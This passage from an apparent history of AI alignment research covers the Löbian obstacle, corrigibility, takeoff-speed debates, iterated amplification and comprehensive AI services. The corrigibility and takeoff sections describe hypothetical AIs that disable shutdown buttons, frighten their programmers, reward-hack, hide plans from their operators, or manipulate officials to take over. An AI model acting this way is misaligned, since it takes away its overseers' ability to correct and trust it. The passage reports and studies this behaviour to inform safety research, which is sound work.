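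They also wrote that the work would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred. This claim is about when takeoff starts, so someone could accept it regardless of how long they think takeoff lasts.

### The Löbian obstacle

Vingean reflection is the topic most closely related to the million code changes. It is named after Vinge's observation that people cannot predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. An AI designing a cleverer successor has the same problem, because if it could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would not be cleverer. The AI therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds.

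Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the simplest version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A "tiling" agent approves the construction of an agent much like itself, which approves another, in a repeating pattern. Imagine an agent whose goal is to keep a greenhouse above freezing. It takes an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action will achieve the goal. It now considers handing control to a faster successor that has the same goal, the same axioms and the same rule. It would like to reason as follows:

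1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action keeps the greenhouse above freezing.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will keep the greenhouse above freezing.

The second line is the difficulty. The agent's own axioms are T, so it would have to prove in T that T's proofs are trustworthy. A theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can do this. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P.

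If T proved every statement of the form "if T proves P, then P", it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that smashing the heaters keeps the greenhouse warm.

Löb's theorem is surprising, but its proof is short. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", where P might be the claim that the moon is made of cheese. Kurt Gödel had shown how to construct sentences that refer to themselves, and his method yields a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then P". The following reasoning is available inside T:

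1. Suppose T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then P", because that is what S amounts to.
2. T can also verify its own proof of S, so T proves "T proves S". Together with the first step, this means that T proves P.
3. By the starting assumption, if T proves P, then P. So if T proves S, then P.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is S itself, so T has now proved S.
5. From S and step 3, P follows, and the moon is made of cheese.

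The argument needs only a few ordinary rules about what a system can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy obey similar rules and become inconsistent when they describe agents that reflect on themselves.

An agent can still vouch for axioms weaker than its own. Let T₁ consist of T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. After five handovers, the agent uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor. An AI that planned a million changes would need to start with a million layers and lose one each time, so its ability to justify its decisions would shrink while its other abilities grew. People discussing the paper called this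 "telomere shortening", after the chromosome caps that shorten as cells divide.

### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper included two ways around the loss. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, describes both as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. In one of them, theory number n includes the assumption that the next theory is sound, unless n encodes a proof that standard set theory contradicts itself. Each theory can prove that its own number encodes no such proof, but none can prove this for all later numbers, which is enough to block Löb's argument.

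Weaver suggested replacing truth with a weaker notion of what an agent may assert. He also noted that the problem becomes much easier if the new agent may think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean that it could rewrite only certain parts of its code. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that some proof-based agents can tile in environments with a particular causal structure.

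An agent that trusts its successors too readily can put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it never presses it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), MIRI's later overview of its research, says this "procrastination paradox" affects agents that trust their future selves without reason. According to the overview, the positive results so far applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop looking once they find a good enough option.

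Real agents would reason with probabilities, which changes the problem. Christiano worked with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász on a system that can have nearly accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If it gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, it is certain that the probability is in that range. But in the discussion of the tiling paper, a participant wrote that nobody could give an example of an algorithm that had this property and was also certain of having it.

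Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong's observation did not show that such agents would preserve their goals. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results on goal preservation for agents that maximise expected utility, twelve years after the original paper. The obstacle has also remained a concern for AI designs that came after those that first inspired it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) counts it among the limits on self-improving language models and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

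The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015) concedes that real-world agents are unlikely to run on proofs alone, but calls proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. One critic in the 2013 discussion asked why this model was more relevant than treating a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and said there might be ten billion equally plausible models. Yudkowsky replied that a paper on how an economy could build another economy with the same basic prices would be progress too. This reply is a fair defence of the paper as a starting point, but it gives an outsider little reason to expect the next step to lead to a safe AI.

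### Logical induction and corrigibility

MIRI's best-known mathematical result concerned logical uncertainty, which arises when a reasoner knows exactly how a machine works but doesn't have time to calculate what it will do. Ordinary probability theory assumes that such a reasoner already knows the answer. A MIRI researcher told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but that any general AI would have to manage this sort of uncertainty.

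*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices are good if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in claims that particular distant digits of π are 7, a trader could sell them and make about 20 cents per share on average, because about a tenth of those digits should be 7. To prevent this, the price has to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

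Garrabrant and his colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard. It also learns to trust its own later beliefs, in a probabilistic sense, which is relevant to the problem that Löb's theorem raises for proof. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Someone could judge the result without any opinion about takeoff, since a reasoner with limited time faces the same problem whether it improves quickly or slowly.

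*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, examined how to design an agent that lets its programmers correct it. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* had argued that external constraints would fail because they pit human design skills against a superintelligence. The researchers therefore looked for an agent that would not want to resist correction, and they studied the case of an agent with a shutdown button.

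An agent that expects 100 units of value from continuing its work and none from shutting down has a reason to disable its shutdown button. If its programmers award it 200 units for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself or frighten them into pressing it. Armstrong's proposal, "utility indifference", sets the award at the 100 units the agent would lose, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. But it also gains nothing from keeping the button in working order. If cutting the wire saves a little electricity, the agent will cut it, and it may build successors that have no button, so the paper left the problem unsolved.

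A slow takeoff would give researchers time to study resistance to shutdown in systems too weak to succeed at it. Researchers would still have to find out whether a remedy that worked on those systems would work on stronger ones.

### How much depended on a hard takeoff

One critic of the tiling paper argued that evolution had produced humans, who seem able to overcome any Löbian obstacle to changing themselves. One of the paper's defenders answered that evolution probably never had to solve the problem, because it did not need to make a mind that kept the same goal, with extremely high reliability, through a very large number of self-modifications. On this reasoning, the problem's importance depends on how many changes go unchecked. Suppose each new version of an AI has a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal hidden flaw. A company that releases twenty versions runs a total risk of about 2 per cent,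 which it can reduce by inspecting each one, while an AI that makes a million changes on its own is practically certain to fail.

A hard takeoff is the clearest case in which nobody has time to check an AI's changes to itself. But an AI could also make a million unchecked changes over ten years if its owners found inspection too expensive. The amount of human review matters more here than how long the changes take, although early writing about seed AI usually treated the two together.

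Yudkowsky's distrust of tests, which he had already expressed to Hanson, does not depend on a fast takeoff. In the 2013 discussion of MIRI's strategy, he told the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that he would trust a thousand draws from a barrel to predict the next one, but that 10,000 simulations were not the same kind of evidence about one trial in the real world. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he described the problem as having to succeed "on the first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is able to kill everyone if its makers have got it wrong.

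A slow takeoff also has a first time when an AI could defeat its makers. Gradual progress makes that situation more similar to earlier ones, but how much this helps depends on whether an AI that could already deceive its makers would behave differently once it could also defeat them. The argument is a good reason to want understanding in advance, but it doesn't show that the understanding has to come from logic and decision theory.

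Other participants doubted that safety had to be designed in from the start. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in development they could add safety. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked about a visual system made of neural networks whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with using one in a Friendly AI, because it would make no decisions about how the AI changed itself. He was much more worried about adding safety to a complete system built without it.

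Muehlhauser said in the same discussion that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was therefore working on a kind of AI it did not expect to be the easiest to build. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of handing results to a random AI project shortly before it destroyed the world, and was counting on a project that had taken safety seriously from the start. This plan suited a hard takeoff, in which a small team with a few deep insights might overtake much larger ones. If progress came from many companies with large budgets, a slower and more careful project would probably finish behind them.

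Delegation was another point of disagreement. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano accepted that how an agent could trust its own reasoning was still partly an open philosophical question. But he expected researchers to answer it on the way to human-level AI, or to be able to leave it safely to an AI of that level. A reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* objected that safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. This argument is most useful to someone who expects a long interval between the prototype and the dangerous machine.

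### Karnofsky's tool AI

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had questioned the emphasis on self-directed agents. His second objection, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, was that the institute neglected the distinction between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is far better than a person at planning routes, but it only displays the best route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI could similarly calculate which action best served a purpose and report it, leaving people to decide what to do. They could then use such tools to study the dangers of agents before building any.

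Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* renamed tool AIs "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". He argued that Google Maps is safe partly because its programmers know exactly what makes a route good. A plan to cure cancer might have millions of consequences, and a person could read about only a few of them. Selecting the ones worth reporting would require a model of what people care about, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. The institute added that comparing tools with other designs was part of what it meant by Friendly AI research.

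Karnofsky was right that powerful AI could begin as something closer to a tool. Language models mostly answered questions for several years before developers gave them extensive control of computers. But the change was easy to make. If a program ranks possible actions, a developer only has to replace the instruction to report the best one with an instruction to carry it out. Having useful tools first may give people time to prepare, as in a soft takeoff, but the tools can also shorten that time by helping with AI research.

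### Outside reviews and MIRI's change of strategy

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, by then run by Karnofsky, examined MIRI's mathematics and published *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda*. The first paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about letting a computer proof system reason about its own proofs, and had one external and two internal reviewers. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000, although its explanation of the grant compared the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. In 2017 it awarded another $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of *Logical Induction*.

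MIRI was already broadening its work. Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out a second agenda of eight research areas for advanced systems built by machine learning. Some concerned how to specify what an AI should value, and others how to limit the damage if its goals were slightly wrong. Christiano's "prosaic alignment" addressed the same kind of system. In a 2018 update, Soares announced that MIRI had also begun new lines of research and would keep most of the results private by default, in case they helped people build dangerous AI sooner.

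In December 2020, MIRI reported that this newer research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In its January 2024 strategy statement, MIRI said that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it put policy and public communication first. It set out to persuade governments to stop anyone from developing the most advanced AI, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

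Yudkowsky and Soares still believed that people would have to get a superintelligence right on the first critical try, but they had lost confidence that anyone would understand enough beforehand. In 2000 Yudkowsky had urged supporters to fight regulation so that a careful project could finish first. MIRI now wants an international agreement that would restrict large concentrations of AI chips and let inspectors monitor them. Hibbard had proposed similar measures to Yudkowsky in 2003.

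## Paul Christiano and the case for working with machine learning

Christiano had worked with Yudkowsky on one answer to the Löbian obstacle, but by 2016 he thought most alignment research should start from the machine-learning systems that companies were already building. His career followed this view. According to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him, Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, and then worked at the Alignment Research Center. He was also an associate of FHI.

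Christiano knew MIRI's arguments well, but he disagreed with MIRI about takeoff and chose different research problems. He is therefore a good case for testing whether views on takeoff shaped research, although his choice of problems may also reflect his disagreement with MIRI about what kind of AI people were likely to build.

### Prosaic alignment

In his November 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment", Christiano considered the possibility that people would build general AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, perhaps only by giving known learning methods much more computing power and data. He called such a system prosaic, put the chance of it above 10 per cent, and argued that aligning it should probably be the largest focus of current research.

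Christiano expected developers to train a prosaic AI mainly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more of a numerical reward. This works well for games, which have scores, but nobody knew how to write a score for what people want. He imagined an automated company whose AI learns to maximise profit. While the AI is weak, it makes cheaper goods and the law restrains it. Once it is stronger than its owners and the police, it may profit more by manipulating officials or extorting rivals. Developers could agree to keep their systems weak enough to control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few violators might overtake everyone else.

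Christiano argued that there was a limit to how much researchers could gain by waiting until they knew what advanced AI would look like. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different safety method, a researcher who picks one today has a one in four chance of being right. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make the work at most four times as productive. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within fifteen years, and he thought an early arrival made a prosaic design more likely.

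Some MIRI researchers believed that nobody could align a prosaic AI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought they had no grounds for confidence, since it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If they were right, he wanted strong evidence, because developers would probably not change course without it.

The argument does not require a slow takeoff. Christiano listed surprisingly rapid progress as one thing that would make prosaic AI more dangerous, so anyone who expected a hard takeoff would have an extra reason to start early. The argument depends more on AI methods staying similar over time. If one unforeseen insight produced an AI unlike the systems of 2016, some of the work on existing systems would be wasted, though Christiano expected even that AI to use many of the same techniques.

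### Iterated amplification

Continuity matters more to the method that Christiano proposed for training such systems. A person can reward an AI for a good summary of a page, but can't easily judge a plan for a national power grid. Iterated amplification is meant to give the person help that improves along with the AI:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes them to copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers.
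2. Developers train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly.
3. The person uses copies of the new assistant to tackle harder questions, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the first assistant answers as well as a person who has thought for one minute, and each cycle multiplies that thinking time by ten. If training loses nothing, the assistant's answers match ten minutes of thought after one cycle and a million minutes, or nearly two years, after six. At every stage, a person working with many copies of the old assistant supervises a new one that is only about as capable as the group.

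A large jump in ability would break this chain. For example, the group might be able to do 100 minutes' worth of thinking when a new training technique produces an assistant that can do a million. If the assistant proposed a plan with a flaw that would take a month to find, the group would miss it, because nobody would have built the intermediate assistants that could have helped with the check. The group would then reward the plan for looking good, and later training would strengthen whatever made it look good.

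Iterated amplification depends more on small steps than on a slow takeoff. The six cycles could take six years, or a single week if people had to contribute very little to each one.

In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tried the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a simple program in place of the person. The system learned to solve the problems without anyone supplying the correct answers to the hard ones. A shortest-path problem breaks neatly into parts, but it is much less clear that a person could divide up a moral judgement or a new scientific idea in the same way.

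Yudkowsky objected that the assistants would not be faithful enough for the method to work. In his view, training an AI to do something produces an AI that mostly does it but also has strange, unintended faults. A structure made of thousands of copies might then compound the faults along with the abilities, however small the steps are.

### An agenda that left takeoff out

Christiano was also one of six researchers who in June 2016 published a list of problems that required no position on takeoff. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot:

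- *Side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because going around it takes longer.
- *Reward hacking:* the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- *Scalable supervision:* the robot cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away.
- *Safe exploration:* the robot should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift:* habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

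Two of the six, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had questioned Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. All six thought that extreme scenarios tended to make discussion of accidents speculative, and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. An engineer who considered superintelligence a fantasy could still work on any of the five problems.

Someone who expected a hard takeoff could also work on the problems in *Concrete Problems*. The tiny mannequins that Yudkowsky described to Hibbard in 2003 are an example of reward hacking. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year as *Concrete Problems*, introduced a project on the assumption that future general AI might share many qualities with existing machine-learning systems. This overlap is evidence that takeoff views did not strongly influence which problems researchers chose. Those views had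 more effect on what researchers would accept as a solution. A robot that has stopped breaking vases is much more encouraging to someone who expects the next model to be slightly more capable than to someone who expects a leap.

### "Slow" takeoff at 19 per cent a year

Christiano defended his prediction of a slow takeoff in "Takeoff Speeds", which he published on 24 February 2018. By slow takeoff he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise every one-year doubling would meet the definition, because output would also double over a four-year period containing that year.

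An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows by 100 per cent. World output was then growing by 3 or 4 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 20 years. The table shows annual growth in two imaginary economies, one for each kind of takeoff.

| Year | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% |
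| 3 | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 15% | 3% |
| 5 | 25% | 4% |
| 6 | 35% | 4% |
| 7 | 60% | 5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

In the slow takeoff, output slightly more than doubles between the start of year 3 and the end of year 6. By the start of year 8, the economy is 3.7 times its original size, compared with 1.3 times in the fast takeoff. People in the slow takeoff have had plenty of warning, but the first year of 100 per cent growth comes only five years after the first year of 10 per cent growth. Christiano expected the critical period to last only a few years and thought people could easily mishandle it if they had not prepared.

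*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes this kind of growth as "continuous, but fast". The growth rate rises as the economy grows, so a smooth curve can lead from a few per cent a year to explosive change. The durations in Christiano's test are also fairly arbitrary. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which means annual growth of about 9 per cent before about 41 per cent. He was not certain of this, and gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

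Christiano's main argument was that a worse version of something is usually easier to build. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably have a slightly weaker one, which would be almost as useful and would already have transformed the economy. If a project can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been profitable six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits. He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

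Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build machines. AI developers try to make every system as useful as possible, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be much more useful than a chimpanzee. He acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest historical exception to the pattern he described.

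If weaker systems change the world first, researchers will have useful and perhaps dangerous AI to study before they face a superintelligence. Christiano thought many of his colleagues were planning for a world that looked like 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His later essay "What Failure Looks Like" described how things could go wrong without such a project.

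### How often technology jumps

Katja Grace led AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. On the day "Takeoff Speeds" appeared, her *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) introduced a collection of arguments for a jump in ability near the arrival of general AI. She found the debate disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind and much of the evidence existed only in private conversations. She thought AI or a small group could take over the world without a sudden jump, but was less likely to.

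AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate. If a record normally rises by one unit a year and one invention adds 50, the invention counts as 50 years of progress. The group found no convincing argument that AI was more likely than other technologies to make a large jump, and it considered the base rate of such jumps across all technologies extremely low. It still called the question open.

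AI Impacts also looked for such jumps in history. In 2020 it reported finding ten events, across 37 technological trends, that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge, which nearly doubled the record for the longest span, and the first nuclear weapons. At the previous rate, explosives would have taken thousands of years to release as much energy for their weight as nuclear weapons did. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, which is closer to the kind of usefulness Christiano had in mind.

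The survey supports Christiano's claim that jumps are unusual, since it found ten in 37 trends even though the group had deliberately looked for likely candidates and some of the trends covered centuries. It is weaker evidence that AI will not make one. Several of the ten, including the bridge, happened because somebody decided to build something much larger, and an AI company can do the same with a training run.

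Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, examined Yudkowsky and Bostrom's classic case for AI risk in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview. He thought it relied heavily on a sudden jump to an extremely capable system and gave too little support for expecting one. With gradual progress, people would probably see smaller versions of a problem first and have a chance to fix them.

Garfinkel also doubted that developers would give an AI great abilities and leave its goals for later. A machine's goals and abilities usually improve together, because a robot that cleans a room by destroying the furniture is useless. This is a good objection to the idea that developers would finish building an intelligence before giving it values. It is weaker against the possibility of an AI that only pretends to have good goals, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Garfinkel concluded that people had based safety research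 on arguments that had received too little scrutiny, not that the research was a mistake.

Tom Adamczewski argued in "A shift in arguments for AI risk" (2019) that the early case depended on a jump that would give one AI a decisive advantage. Many people had since dropped that premise but kept the conclusion, perhaps simply because they were attached to it. Nobody had written out the newer arguments in comparable detail.

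Part of the change has a more innocent explanation. Christiano, one of the main people making the newer arguments, had not first defended the old ones and then lost confidence in them. Parts of Bostrom's case also never depended on the speed of takeoff. But anyone who stopped assuming that an AI would gain a decisive advantage owed readers another explanation of how an AI with bad goals would cause a catastrophe.

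### The 2021 debate

Yudkowsky answered "Takeoff Speeds" in September 2021 with a long series of comments, then argued with Christiano in a chat. They disagreed first about the economy (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky mainly expected that growth would stay at about 5 per cent a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He saw no reason to expect economic output to double over four years before that.

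He disputed the inference that a slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design, he argued, but far less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators would have a reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting. He also returned to the example of a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 1.001 than at 0.999.

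Yudkowsky also thought that laws and bureaucracy would keep the effects of weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that designing one in an hour would change little because the remaining delay came from approval and distribution. Christiano replied that growth would come from less regulated activities, such as making chips, robots and solar panels. He expected Google alone to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research before a takeoff.

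Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, joined the discussion the following week. In their published conversation, she asked Christiano and Yudkowsky how long an AI would need to improve itself from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought it could take anywhere from two hours to two years. Christiano thought two years was likely and dismissed two hours, because an AI that could do it in two years would appear before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would appear first, but said it might do so less than two years before the faster one, which would then finish first.

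Christiano tentatively guessed that the time an AI needed for this would halve every year. At that rate, it would take about thirteen years to fall from two years to two hours, and an AI that needed two years would have finished long before then. Yudkowsky expected a threshold below which an AI would never take off by itself and above which it would do so quickly. The most extreme case Christiano considered plausible also ended sharply. AI's output would double once a year until AI took over the research, and the following doublings would take six months, three months and so on, all within a single year.

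They also disagreed about the board game Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, and Christiano calculated that its successor, AlphaZero, was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012. Programs had previously gained some 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he put AlphaZero perhaps ten years ahead of the trend. This didn't surprise him, because few people had invested in Go before DeepMind did. He expected much more competition over general AI.

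This worried Yudkowsky, who thought AI might resemble the Wright brothers' aeroplane, an odd prototype that succeeded while most of the money was going elsewhere. Christiano agreed that the dispute was over whether general AI would be more like an innovation or an industry, but argued that innovations usually start small and become important only as an industry grows around them. Later in the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that an algorithm that needs little compute to do human-level science either exists or does not. The history of other inventions can't settle that, although it is some evidence about whether one team would find the algorithm long before anyone else.

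Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much of the danger depended on takeoff. Christiano considered the alignment problem "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though he thought a fast takeoff would make early preparation more valuable. Yudkowsky thought much of the danger came from an AI becoming too strong too quickly for anyone to correct it. In 2021, two of the field's most influential researchers therefore had different reasons for worrying about AI, and there had been no single shift in those reasons across the field.

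### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had embarrassed gradualists but would not say what he expected next. They tried to find a way to test their disagreement and mostly failed. If AI made world output grow by 10 per cent in a year, Yudkowsky would concede that this looked like Christiano's forecast, but he could not win a bet on his own view until the world was ending.

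Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, was no easier to bet on. Christiano predicted that its income would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano was right that a view which permits almost any outcome gains no support from the one that occurs. But if there is a threshold, progress below it may look ordinary, so the lack of a bet does not show that Yudkowsky was wrong.

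Christiano and Yudkowsky finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. In this annual contest, the best school-age mathematicians try to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule based on the problems' position and subject.

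Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold, and Yudkowsky gave it 16 per cent. Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators graded its answers. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, but they took two to three days and relied on experts to translate the problems into formal language. OpenAI's model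 worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or the internet, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

Yudkowsky had won the bet, and a comment under its record reports that Christiano confirmed the outcome. Before the contest, Christiano had written in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics was already near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had doubted that a language model could handle the hardest combinatorics problems, and that doubt was more accurate. Both models failed on problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest under his rule.

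Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals were poor evidence of progress in any case. The five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any an AI had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold or looked far more impressive.

The bet's connection to takeoff was weaker still. In 2022 Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That adjustment would be right only if gold were more than twice as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that was not. In the same post, he called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little to do with whether progress is continuous in areas where many people compete. He had also written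 that there were many better questions about takeoff, but that he and Yudkowsky had not been able to find one they disagreed on.

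## Research for a gradual transition with many AI systems

Hanson had used economics to describe a future in which many firms' machines advance together and none takes over. From about 2018, other researchers asked what could still go wrong in such a future. They rejected different parts of the hard-takeoff picture. Drexler still thought progress might be extremely fast but saw no need for a single self-improving machine. Others expected the transition to take decades.

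### Automated research without a self-improving agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that an intelligence explosion does not require a machine that rewrites itself. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, including inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. A company could use a different tool for each task, so no single program has to be good at all of them. A better training algorithm would then improve the next version of every tool. Good's feedback loop would still operate, but across a whole research industry.

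Drexler, then at FHI, called the result "comprehensive AI services". A service is a task that a program performs for a client, and a comprehensive set would cover everything people want done, including the development of new services. In one of his examples, a superhuman translator might contain a great deal of knowledge about chemistry, history and psychology, because all of it helps with difficult texts, but its job would end once it had translated a text. Its developers could test each version and release it as software that did not learn during use. Drexler thought people overlooked the option of separating learning from work because human experts do both with the same brain.

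His argument is about concentration more than speed. He saw no obvious limit to how fast automated research could go, and he warned that accidents, criminal use and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people expected. Calling him a believer in soft takeoff is the same mistake people made about Hanson.

If many separate programs do the work, developers have more ways to control it. They can restrict the information a program receives, or restore a saved version to erase what it has learned. They can also ask independently built systems for competing designs and have other systems check them for faults. MIRI's question of how an agent can trust its successor becomes less important, because no program has to approve its own replacement. Drexler thought basic research would need little human supervision, since its results do not act on the world directly. That seems too relaxed, because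 a flaw in a new training method could end up in every product built with it.

### Joining services into an agent

In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) called his account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". People could build superintelligence as a set of services, but they might not choose to. Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage over services. An owner who wants to make money may disagree. She might have separate services for planning, writing software and buying advertising. She can write a short program that repeatedly gets the next step from the planner, sends it to the right service and returns the result to the planner. Each service finishes its task within minutes, but the combined system pursues profit for months, and the owner may never look at most of what it does.

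Drexler conceded much of this. He wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone would probably build the agents unless others actively prevented it. He also thought that interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He hoped that superhuman security services would exist by then and could contain a dangerous agent. That depends on the security services arriving before the agent, but the owner's short program is much easier to write than a security system that could stop a superintelligence.

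Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler thought his model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated.

### Dafoe's three perspectives

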